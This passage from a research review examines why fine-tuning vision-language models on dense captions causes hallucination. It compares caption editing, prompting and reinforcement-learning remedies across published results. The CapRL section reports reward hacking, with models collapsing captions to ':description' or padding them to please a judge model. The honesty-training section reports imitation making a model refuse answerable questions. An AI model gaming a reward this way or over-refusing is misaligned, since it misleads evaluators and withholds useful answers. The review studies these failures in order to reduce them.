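| Unknown details removed | 33.7% | 58.9% | 25.8% | 55 |

Removing unknown details worked slightly better than removing random ones on every measure. KnowAda, which targets unknown details, lowered the contradicted share by 13.5 points, and random removal lowered it by 12.5, or 93% as much. The clearest advantage of targeting was in coverage, which was 1.9 points higher in captions of the same length.

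Even this small advantage isn't entirely certain. The paper's main results give a supported share of 56.9% for what appears to be the same KnowAda model, which would put it behind the random version. The test set of 4,000 photos is large enough to measure a one-point difference, but there is only one result for each version, and repeating the training could give a slightly different score.

Yanuka and colleagues conclude from this comparison that unknown information causes hallucination. The difference is too small to support that conclusion by itself, but the comparison may also understate the importance of unseen details. About half of the questions for each caption were unknown, so removing half of the details at random would also remove about half of the unknown ones. Random removal was therefore a weaker form of the same treatment. Starting from 6.2 known and 6.2 unknown details, for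 example, it leaves about 3.1 of each, while KnowAda leaves all 6.2 known details and none of the unknown ones.

However, this overlap doesn't fully explain the result. Random removal halves the number of unseen details, but they still make up about half of what remains. If the share of errors in a model's captions depended only on the proportion of unseen details in its training captions, that share should have stayed near 47.2% after random removal. It fell to 34.7%, so the length of the captions, or how specific they are, must also matter.

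Random editing could also make a model vague in the right places. Take the earlier example of images in which a model can't tell whether there are two, three or four vehicles, and suppose the editor changes the number to "several" in half of the captions. The model learns these probabilities:

| Next word | Model can't count the vehicles | Model can see three |
|---|---|---|
| "several" | 50% | 50% |
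| "three" | 22.5% | 50% |
| "two" | 15% | 0% |
| "four" | 12.5% | 0% |

If the model always writes the most likely word, it chooses "several" whenever it can't count. When it can count, "three" is as likely as "several", so it still gives the number some of the time. Random edits would then reduce guessing more than they reduce correct details, much as KnowAda does. This may not happen in practice, since random "I don't know" answers had no such selective effect in Kang and colleagues' trivia experiments.

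The 20% threshold weakens the contrast further, because LLaVA usually got many of the "unknown" details right. A sharper test would compare removing only details that the model nearly always gets wrong with removing the same number that it nearly always gets right. Removing the details it gets right should do little to lower the contradicted share if unseen details are the problem, but should help as much as removing the others if captions do harm just by being long and specific.

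Another good test would be to train LLaVA on the captions edited for PaliGemma. Yanuka and colleagues had the captions needed for this test but didn't report running it.

### Cutting sentences and simplifying captions

Yanuka and colleagues also compared KnowAda with two simpler ways of editing captions. They either removed varying numbers of whole sentences or asked Gemini to remove difficult details, to varying degrees, without testing what LLaVA could see. When they plotted the share of supported statements against coverage, KnowAda gave the best balance between the two at every threshold.

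KnowAda's phrase edits worked better than cutting whole sentences, which suggests that the detail within sentences matters as well as the length of the caption. Cutting leaves the remaining sentences as detailed as before, while KnowAda reduces the detail within each sentence. If long captions did harm only by teaching a model not to stop, cutting sentences should have worked as well as editing phrases.

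KnowAda's lead over Gemini's simplified captions may come from how it edits rather than from targeting. Gemini had to judge difficulty without knowing LLaVA's weaknesses, but the random version of KnowAda did almost as well as the targeted one. KnowAda converts a caption into specific questions and rewrites the phrases that answer them, whereas a general request to simplify may remove more or less than intended.

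ICC and DFN, two filters that select whole examples from a dataset, only slightly improved the supported share. Discarding whole examples also barely changed the scores in LLaVA-RLHF. If nearly every dense caption contains some details that the model can't see, choosing between captions won't remove many of those details.

### Testing the same captions on newer models

The KnowAda results compare full captions with edited ones but don't include the models' scores before fine-tuning, so they can't show whether training on the full captions made the models worse. In *ReflectCAP*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare scores before and after fine-tuning for two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-4B. They fine-tuned both on the 9,647 human captions in DOCCI's training set and tested them on 400 images from ImageInWords, using the factuality and coverage measures from Lee and colleagues.

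They also captioned the same photos with their own method, ReflectCAP, and trained each model on those captions. In ReflectCAP, a model first captions about 30 images, then compares its captions with human ones and lists what it got wrong and what it left out. It condenses these lists into two short sets of notes, one on what to avoid, such as inferring colours that are unclear, and one on what to include, such as railings and other architectural details.

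For a new image, the model writes one caption using the first set of notes and another using the second. It then merges them, checking any additions against the image and following the first caption if the two captions conflict. Used this way, without training, ReflectCAP raised InternVL3.5-4B's coverage from 54.9% to 61.3% and left its factuality almost unchanged.

| Model | Training captions | Factuality | Coverage |
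|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Human | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ReflectCAP | 69.9% | 63.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | None | 64.1% | 54.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Human | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | ReflectCAP | 66.5% | 61.6% |

Training on accurate human captions lowered factuality by 11.2 points in one model and 5.9 in the other, while raising coverage by only 0.1 and 1.6 points. Training on ReflectCAP's captions raised both factuality and coverage, so fine-tuning on detailed captions isn't harmful in itself.

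Min and colleagues attribute this result to the human captions describing details the models can't perceive, while ReflectCAP's captions don't. The result fits that explanation, but the two sets of captions differ in many other ways, including style and possibly length. The paper doesn't specify which model wrote the ReflectCAP training captions. If each student wrote its own, the text would also have been more familiar to it than human prose. The experiment didn't include captions with random details removed, so it is a weaker test than KnowAda's of whether unseen details are the cause. ReflectCAP's notes also came from comparisons with human captions in the ImageInWords collection, which may have steered the models towards the kinds of detail that score well on the test.

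### How the factuality score treats human detail

The measure may account for part of the drop. DOCCI's human captions score only about 63% for factuality, so a model that learned to write exactly like the annotators might score lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did before training. As a rough estimate, this effect could explain about half of Qwen's 11.2-point drop, but only about a fifth of InternVL3.5-4B's.

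Lee and colleagues have some evidence that their measure isn't biased against human writing. They compared its scores with people's judgements of captions by LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and human writers, and found a correlation of 0.61. The correlation was only 0.18 for a measure that relied solely on a reference caption, because it gave lower scores to human captions written in a different style from the reference. But LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP make many errors, so a measure can easily score human captions above theirs. Lee and colleagues' measure also gave GPT-4V's captions between 77% and 79%, well above its scores for the human captions, although the annotators in the DOCCI study found the human captions at least as accurate.

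Human ratings avoid this problem, and they are more favourable to training on DOCCI. Onoe and colleagues fine-tuned PaLI, a Google model with 5 billion parameters, on the full captions. When raters compared captions of 100 photos, they judged PaLI more accurate than LLaVA-1.5 7B in 34% of ratings and less accurate in 32%, with no preference in the rest. PaLI's captions were also more detailed and about a third longer (122 words instead of 90). GPT-4V was more accurate than PaLI but less detailed. So a fairly small model can learn from dense human captions without becoming less accurate than LLaVA-1.5. However, this version of PaLI had no earlier training in captioning, so it is unknown how accurate it would have been if trained on simpler captions.

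### The harm appears in the first pass

Min and colleagues measured factuality after each of three passes through the training captions:

| Model | Training captions | Before training | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Human | 68.3% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ReflectCAP | 68.3% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 69.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Human | 64.1% | 59.4% | 57.6% | 58.2% |
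| InternVL3.5-4B | ReflectCAP | 64.1% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% |

With human captions, all of Qwen's loss and about four-fifths of InternVL's came in the first pass, but in the text experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, the harm came only after five to ten passes.

A model can't memorise much about individual photos in one pass through the training data, so the loss of factuality must come from something it learns across the captions, such as how much detail to give. Stopping training early would therefore not have prevented that loss in these captioners.

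A KnowAda experiment on a larger dataset gave a similar result. Yanuka and colleagues trained PaliGemma for one pass over 95,000 captions from PixelProse. Editing the captions lowered the model's contradicted share from 44.1% to 35.0% and barely changed its coverage (38.4% to 38.2%), even though the captions it wrote became a third shorter. Gemini wrote the PixelProse captions, so some of this benefit may have come from removing false details.

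The model may have had enough training to forget some of what it knew. Zucchet and colleagues saw a small language model lose much of its earlier knowledge within a few hundred updates, and each pass in Min and colleagues' set-up involved about 600. But training on ReflectCAP's captions involved the same number of updates and raised factuality, so any forgetting must depend on what the captions contain.

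### Three human captions in the prompt

Another experiment in *ReflectCAP* involved no training. Min and colleagues put three randomly chosen human captions in the prompt as examples and asked eight models to describe new images.

| Model | Factuality | Change | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 64.1% → 49.4% | −14.7 | 54.9% → 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.3% → 49.9% | −18.4 | 57.9% → 56.6% |
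| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.9% → 64.9% | −7.0 | 64.0% → 64.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.5% → 63.2% | −9.3 | 57.8% → 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.3% → 71.3% | −5.0 | 69.2% → 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.9% → 77.1% | −1.8 | 62.6% → 67.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.2% → 73.4% | −5.8 | 72.5% → 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6% → 81.9% | −1.7 | 68.1% → 71.5% |

Three examples in the prompt hurt Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-4B more than fine-tuning on 9,647 examples did. The prompt examples didn't change the models' weights, so neither forgetting nor a newly learned habit can explain the loss. These models could evidently already guess, and asking them to write like a careful human annotator was enough to make them guess more.

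This suggests a milder version of Schulman's argument for captions. Fine-tuning on dense captions may mainly make a detailed style the model's default, rather than teach it to guess. The model would then guess when that style requires a detail it can't see, such as a number. On this reading, unseen details still matter, because a model that could see them wouldn't need to guess. But the harm might be easy to undo by asking for a plainer description.

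A difference in style would also explain why random removal worked nearly as well as KnowAda. Both gave LLaVA shorter, less specific captions, and imitating them would lead it to include fewer details it couldn't see.

The results across models fit this account. The models that were initially most factual generally lost the least factuality, and six of the eight gained coverage, as expected if they could see more of the details that the style requires. GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.7 points of factuality and gained 3.4 points of coverage, which many users would consider a good tradeoff.

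Small models may also handle complicated prompts poorly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-4B were the only two models whose coverage fell along with their factuality, and a model that was only producing more detail should have gained some coverage. These two may have copied details from the example captions into descriptions of unrelated images. Such copying would be more likely if the examples were given without their photos, but the paper doesn't specify whether they were.

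In a separate test in the same paper, Min and colleagues put both sets of ReflectCAP notes in one prompt instead of using them separately and merging the results. InternVL3.5-4B's factuality fell from 66.6% to 55.8% and its coverage from 62.4% to 58.8%, while GPT-4.1-mini's factuality stayed at 84.8%. The prompt contained no human captions, and half of its notes were warnings about what to avoid. So details that small models couldn't see can't fully explain how the three examples affected them.

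### Separating style from a habit of guessing

To separate the two, researchers could train one copy of a model on the full DOCCI captions and another on the KnowAda versions, then test both on more than dense captions. They could ask each copy for a one-sentence description and ask it direct questions about details it can't make out, allowing "I can't tell" as an answer. If the first copy makes more errors than the second only in long captions, it has learned a style. If it also gives confident wrong answers to the direct questions more often, it has learned the broader habit that Schulman described.

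Researchers could extend the prompt experiment in a similar way, using three full human captions, three with random details removed, and three that are as long as the full ones but mention only large, obvious objects. If the long, simple captions caused as large a drop as the full ones, the problem would be the length of the prompt or output. If they caused little or no drop, the demand for fine detail would be the more likely cause.

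## Whether training on the model's own outputs avoids the problem

Training a model to copy captions that describe details it cannot perceive may teach it to guess. One possible remedy is to train it on captions it writes itself. A program or another model scores these captions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning on on-policy data, meaning text generated by the model being trained.

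When a model trains on its own captions, any benefit has to come from scoring them. If the model only imitates captions it has just written, the word shares $q$ in the training text equal its own probabilities $p_\theta$. The loss is already at its minimum, so the average update is zero and the model keeps guessing as before.

### Why a reward can favour "several"

Take again the images in which a model can't tell whether there are two, three or four vehicles. Imitation penalises "several" there because no training caption uses it, but a reward can value it directly. Suppose a correct number earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "several" earns 0.2. The average rewards are then:

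| Word | Model can't count the vehicles | Model can see three |
|---|---|---|
| "two" | −0.40 | −1 |
| "three" | −0.10 | 1 |
| "four" | −0.50 | −1 |
| "several" | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The best policy is to write "several" in the first case and "three" in the second. With these values, giving a number is the better choice only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right, the same threshold as in the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues.

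Training on the model's own outputs avoids the problem only under certain conditions. The model must already sometimes write a vague word such as "several", because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries. The scorer must have the true count. A wrong number must also score lower than a vague word. If both scored zero, "three" would be the better choice even at a 45% chance of being right.

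### A scorer that misses the same errors

Sun and colleagues encountered the second condition with LLaVA-RLHF. Their first reward model started from a fine-tuned LLaVA and sometimes missed hallucinations, so they gave the later one facts about each image, such as the human captions for COCO photos. They also penalized long responses and wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA.

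| Training | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Plain reward model, 7 billion parameters | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
| Plain reward model, 13 billion parameters | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| Reward model with facts, 13 billion parameters | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

The larger plain reward model received sharper images than the LLaVA it was scoring, but the MMHal-Bench score still didn't change. The general quality score on LLaVA-Bench rose by seven points, a mismatch that Sun and colleagues attribute to the model learning to write longer answers. Only the version with facts, including captions, reduced hallucination, by 0.3 points out of 6. That version also had the new penalties, so the captions may not account for all of the improvement.

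Two of their examples show a mixed effect. In one, the fine-tuned model was asked the gender of a motorcycle's rider when nobody was riding it, and it answered "a man". After reinforcement learning, the model replied that the image didn't provide enough information, though it still wrote as if there were a rider. In the other, a person inferred from a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" slogan that the photo showed an airport in Houston. The trained model named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and claimed that a sign gave this name. Houston has a second large airport, so the name looks like a guess.

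### Scoring captions by the questions they answer

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judge with a test of the caption's usefulness. A vision-language model writes a caption, and a text-only model then answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. The reward is the share of questions the text-only model answers correctly.

Training uses a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of captions for each image. Each caption's advantage is

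$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every word in an above-average caption becomes more likely, and every word in a below-average one less likely.

On its own, this reward would encourage guessing, because it penalizes a wrong number no more than a missing one. Suppose a question about the number of vehicles has four options. If the caption gives the number as "three", the text-only model is right 45% of the time in the example above. If the caption uses "several" instead, the text-only model has to guess and may be right only about 25% of the time.

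The choice of questions reduces this problem. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote them, and Xing and colleagues kept only those that the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. They wanted questions that require the image, and they used the small model to save compute. But they then trained that same model, so the filter limited the reward mostly to details the model could make out, much as KnowAda does for captions, although some lucky guesses would have passed.

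Training on about 75,000 images made the model's captions much more useful for answering questions. In Prism, a test that also has a text-only model answer questions from captions, the average score rose from 39.9 to 48.3, matching Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The largest gain was on infographics, from 40.2 to 64.8. Scores on MMStar, a more general test, rose from 46.4 to 55.0.

Using a vision-language model as the judge worked less well. One judge favoured short captions, and the captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". Another favoured long ones, and the model learned to add passages unrelated to the image. The resulting models' Prism averages were 38.4 and 42.5, respectively.

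Prism closely resembles the training reward, so it mainly measures how much useful information a caption contains. Neither penalizes a false statement that no question covers. The results therefore show that a small model can learn to write informative captions without copying a stronger model's text, but they provide little evidence about whether it guesses less.

The gain also needed very little supervision. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average on five tests from 40.6 to 48.0, and three questions raised it to 48.5. This suggests that the training mostly got the model to describe details it could already perceive. In *CapRL++*, an extension to video, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to stop models from padding their captions to cover more answers. The penalty starts only at 2,048 tokens, far longer than the captions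 in DOCCI.

Min and colleagues compared CapRL with their note-based method, ReflectCAP, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. CapRL scored 68.4% for factuality and 61.0% for coverage, and ReflectCAP scored 69.6% and 63.7%. Min and colleagues gave both methods the same number of images, although ReflectCAP normally needs about 30 and CapRL had used about 75,000. The comparison therefore may not show either method at its best.

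CapRL's 68.4% and the untrained model's 68.3% aren't safely comparable, so they don't show that factuality stayed the same. The paper doesn't state which images it used for the CapRL comparison, and ReflectCAP's own combined score for the same model is 66.5 in that comparison but 65.4 in the main results.

### Cutting errors without saying less

A model can satisfy a reward that punishes false statements by making fewer statements. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Beyond Saying Less*. When they rewarded whole captions only for avoiding absent objects, the share of absent objects fell to 4%, but coverage collapsed. Rewarding a combination of accuracy and coverage raised coverage, but the share of absent objects climbed to 17%.

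They blame COCO for labeling only 80 kinds of object, so a caption gets no reward for correctly mentioning most others. They also blame GRPO for giving every word in a caption the same advantage, so one invented bench can make the model less likely to mention nine objects it got right.

To fix the first problem, they built DOPA, a dataset that records whether each of 160 kinds of object is present or absent in 5,000 COCO photos. They took the list of objects from the model's own captions. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, labelled the photos, and people checked random samples of 30 images per object until a sample contained no errors.

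For the second problem, their training method, SCAPO, splits each caption into short segments and scores each one separately:

$$r = \begin{cases} -r_h\,\lambda_h(n_{\text{absent}}) & \text{if the segment names an absent object} \\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if it names no object} \\ r_g\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{new}}) + r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{repeated}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The $n$ terms count objects, the $r$ constants set the size of each reward or penalty, and the $\lambda$ functions increase with the count. If the model invents a bench, the penalty now lowers the probability of only the segment that mentions it. The small penalty for naming no object discourages empty sentences.

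Each cell in this table gives the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, followed by coverage. AMBER is a separate set of annotated images.

| Training | COCO labels | DOPA labels | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% / 64.3% | 11.8% / 50.5% | 4.9% / 64.0% |
| SCAPO with COCO labels | 13.9% / 78.8% | 11.6% / 52.0% | 4.6% / 66.1% |
| SCAPO with DOPA labels | 13.4% / 73.7% | 9.4% / 69.6% | 4.8% / 73.2% |

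SCAPO mostly added correct objects. On AMBER, coverage rose by nine points and the share of absent objects hardly changed. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, or about six fewer faulty answers out of 96. GRPO with the same DOPA labels cut the number of facts in a detailed caption from 41.6 to 31.7, while SCAPO kept it at about the original level.

A second method reduced errors more clearly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, also reward coverage, measured against a caption from the model before training. To decide which words deserve credit, they have the model score its own caption twice, once from the image alone and once with object labels and human captions added:

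$$\rho = \frac{p(\text{word} \mid \text{image, labels, human captions})}{p(\text{word} \mid \text{image})}$$

If "bench" becomes less likely when the model is given the labels, its ratio falls below 1. Penalising a caption then lowers the probability of "bench" more than that of words with better support. The human captions guide the scoring, but the model is never trained to reproduce them.

On Qwen3-VL-4B, SARGO lowered object-level CHAIR from 10.3% to 5.8%, with recall almost unchanged (75.7% to 75.9%). Plain GRPO with the same reward left CHAIR at 10.3%. The improvement extended beyond labelled objects. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score in which GPT-4 checks each sentence for any kind of error. By that measure, the share of faulty sentences fell from 34.5% to 25.2% with GRPO and to 13.7% with SARGO.

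Neither SCAPO nor SARGO directly tests the "several vehicles" prediction. SCAPO's reward depends only on which objects a segment names, so "three cars" and "several cars" get the same reward. SARGO's main reward also covers only objects, although its word weights could favour a correct number.

### Changing the image to fit the answer

KnowAda edits captions to fit what a model can see. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) edit the image instead. They collect wrong answers that a model gives or is likely to give, then alter the photo as little as possible to make each answer true. If the wrong answer is that a left-facing giraffe is looking right, an image editor turns its head. After human review, 43,483 edited images with matching answers remained for three models.

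The training combines ordinary imitation of the matching answers with a loss that compares images and answers in both directions. Suppose one image shows three cars, $I_3$, and an edited copy shows two, $I_2$. For the answer "three", one part of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{T(\text{three},\, I_3)/\tau}}{e^{T(\text{three},\, I_3)/\tau} + e^{T(\text{three},\, I_2)/\tau}}$$

where $T$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the image, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences count. A model that guesses from the setting gives "three" the same probability for both images, so this loss stays at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. It can fall only if the model responds to the difference between the images, which ordinary imitation of a single caption doesn't require.

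DreamRealm improved results in 16 of 18 combinations of model and test, using supervised training without reinforcement learning. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on HallusionBench, a hallucination test, and by 11.3 points on pairs of images in MMVP, a test of fine visual differences. The models could evidently learn to see some of what they had been getting wrong, which counts against treating every wrong answer as evidence of a detail beyond the model's vision.

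### Training models to admit what they don't know

A model could also learn to say that it can't tell. Song, Hu and colleagues tried this in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), using questions that require knowledge about what a photo shows. They asked LLaVA-1.5 each question ten times and counted a question as known if at least seven answers were right. For known questions, they marked the correct answer as preferred and "I don't know" as rejected. For unknown questions, they marked "I don't know" as preferred and the model's own most confident wrong answer as rejected.

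They compared imitation of the preferred responses with three methods that use both responses. One of these, DPO, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage, $\beta$ a constant and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes its input between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than it did before. CPO and ORPO are variants that need no reference model.

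The table gives percentages of all test questions for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which couldn't correctly answer 40% of them. The last two columns show results with a prompt that invited the model to say it didn't know and included two examples.

| Training | Right | Admitted ignorance | Right, when invited | Admitted ignorance, when invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 45.5 | 12.4 |
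| Imitation | 34.4 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 36.8 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 42.8 | 24.5 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 40.0 | 26.5 |

The paper's main result is the sum of the last two columns, which rose from 57.9% before training to 67.3% after CPO, while right answers fell by 2.7 points. Imitation taught the model to admit ignorance most often, but also made it refuse many questions it could have answered. So if the training answers fit what a model knows, imitation can teach it to hold back. The problem in the vehicle example comes from captions that never express uncertainty.

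Song and colleagues wanted to study missing knowledge, so they removed questions with unclear images. Their results therefore apply more directly to naming the Taj Mahal than to counting distant limousines. But they also tested the models on unanswerable questions about blurred or obscured photos. When invited to admit ignorance, the untrained model already did so about 84% of the time. Imitation raised this to 95.6%, though a model that always refused would have scored 100%.

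Without such an invitation, models refuse much less often. *MoHoBench*, by Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), has 12,158 questions that the image can't answer, such as why elephants have gathered by the water. The 28 models they tested refused 21.3% of the time on average. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer, so this rate is probably lower than for unanswerable questions in general.

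Five models were also retested on 1,000 of the questions with degraded images. Random noise generally made the models refuse less often, even though it made the images harder to see. Lower contrast had mixed effects. Poor visibility alone therefore doesn't reliably make a model more cautious.

Training raised the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28.9% to at least 97%. But with imitation training, the quality of the model's stated reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10, close to the range for refusals that give no reason. MoHoBench contains no answerable questions, so it can't show whether the model became too cautious. The model's score on MMMU, a general exam-style test, fell by only one point, which suggests it hadn't started refusing everything.

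### Separating the author from the content

If rewards reduce a model's guessing, that doesn't show that imitation caused it. A penalty for naming an absent bench works the same way whether the model learned to add benches from false captions, from captions with details it couldn't perceive, or from words that often appear together. A better test would apply the same reward to two copies of a model, one trained on full human captions and the other on captions without the details it can't perceive. If those details caused the guessing, the reward should help the first copy more, mainly by replacing wrong counts with vaguer words.

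It is also unclear how much it matters who writes the captions. Fine-tuning on ReflectCAP's captions raised factuality while human captions lowered it, but the two sets differed in both wording and content. Wording can have a large effect. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 correct a model's faulty descriptions, then trained the model to prefer the corrected versions. The model picked up GPT-4's style, became less fluent and eventually repeated the same words. Training became stable when GPT-4 rewrote both the true and the false versions. With this change, MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE rose from 51.1% to 86.1%.

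That experiment keeps the author fixed and varies whether the text is true. The question about imitation needs the reverse, with the same details in different authors' words. Researchers could have the student reword DOCCI captions while keeping every detail, including the three limousines, and do the same with the KnowAda versions. Together with the originals, this gives four training sets:

| | Human wording | Student's wording |
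|---|---|---|
| All details | Original captions | Reworded captions |
| Unseen details removed | KnowAda captions | Reworded KnowAda captions |

KnowAda's edits come from Gemini, but they keep most of the human phrasing. Another test would be to train the student on its own rewording of the full captions. If the student hallucinates because the captions describe details it can't perceive, it should hallucinate about as much as it does after training on the originals. If unfamiliar prose is the cause, the rewording should reduce hallucination even though those details remain.
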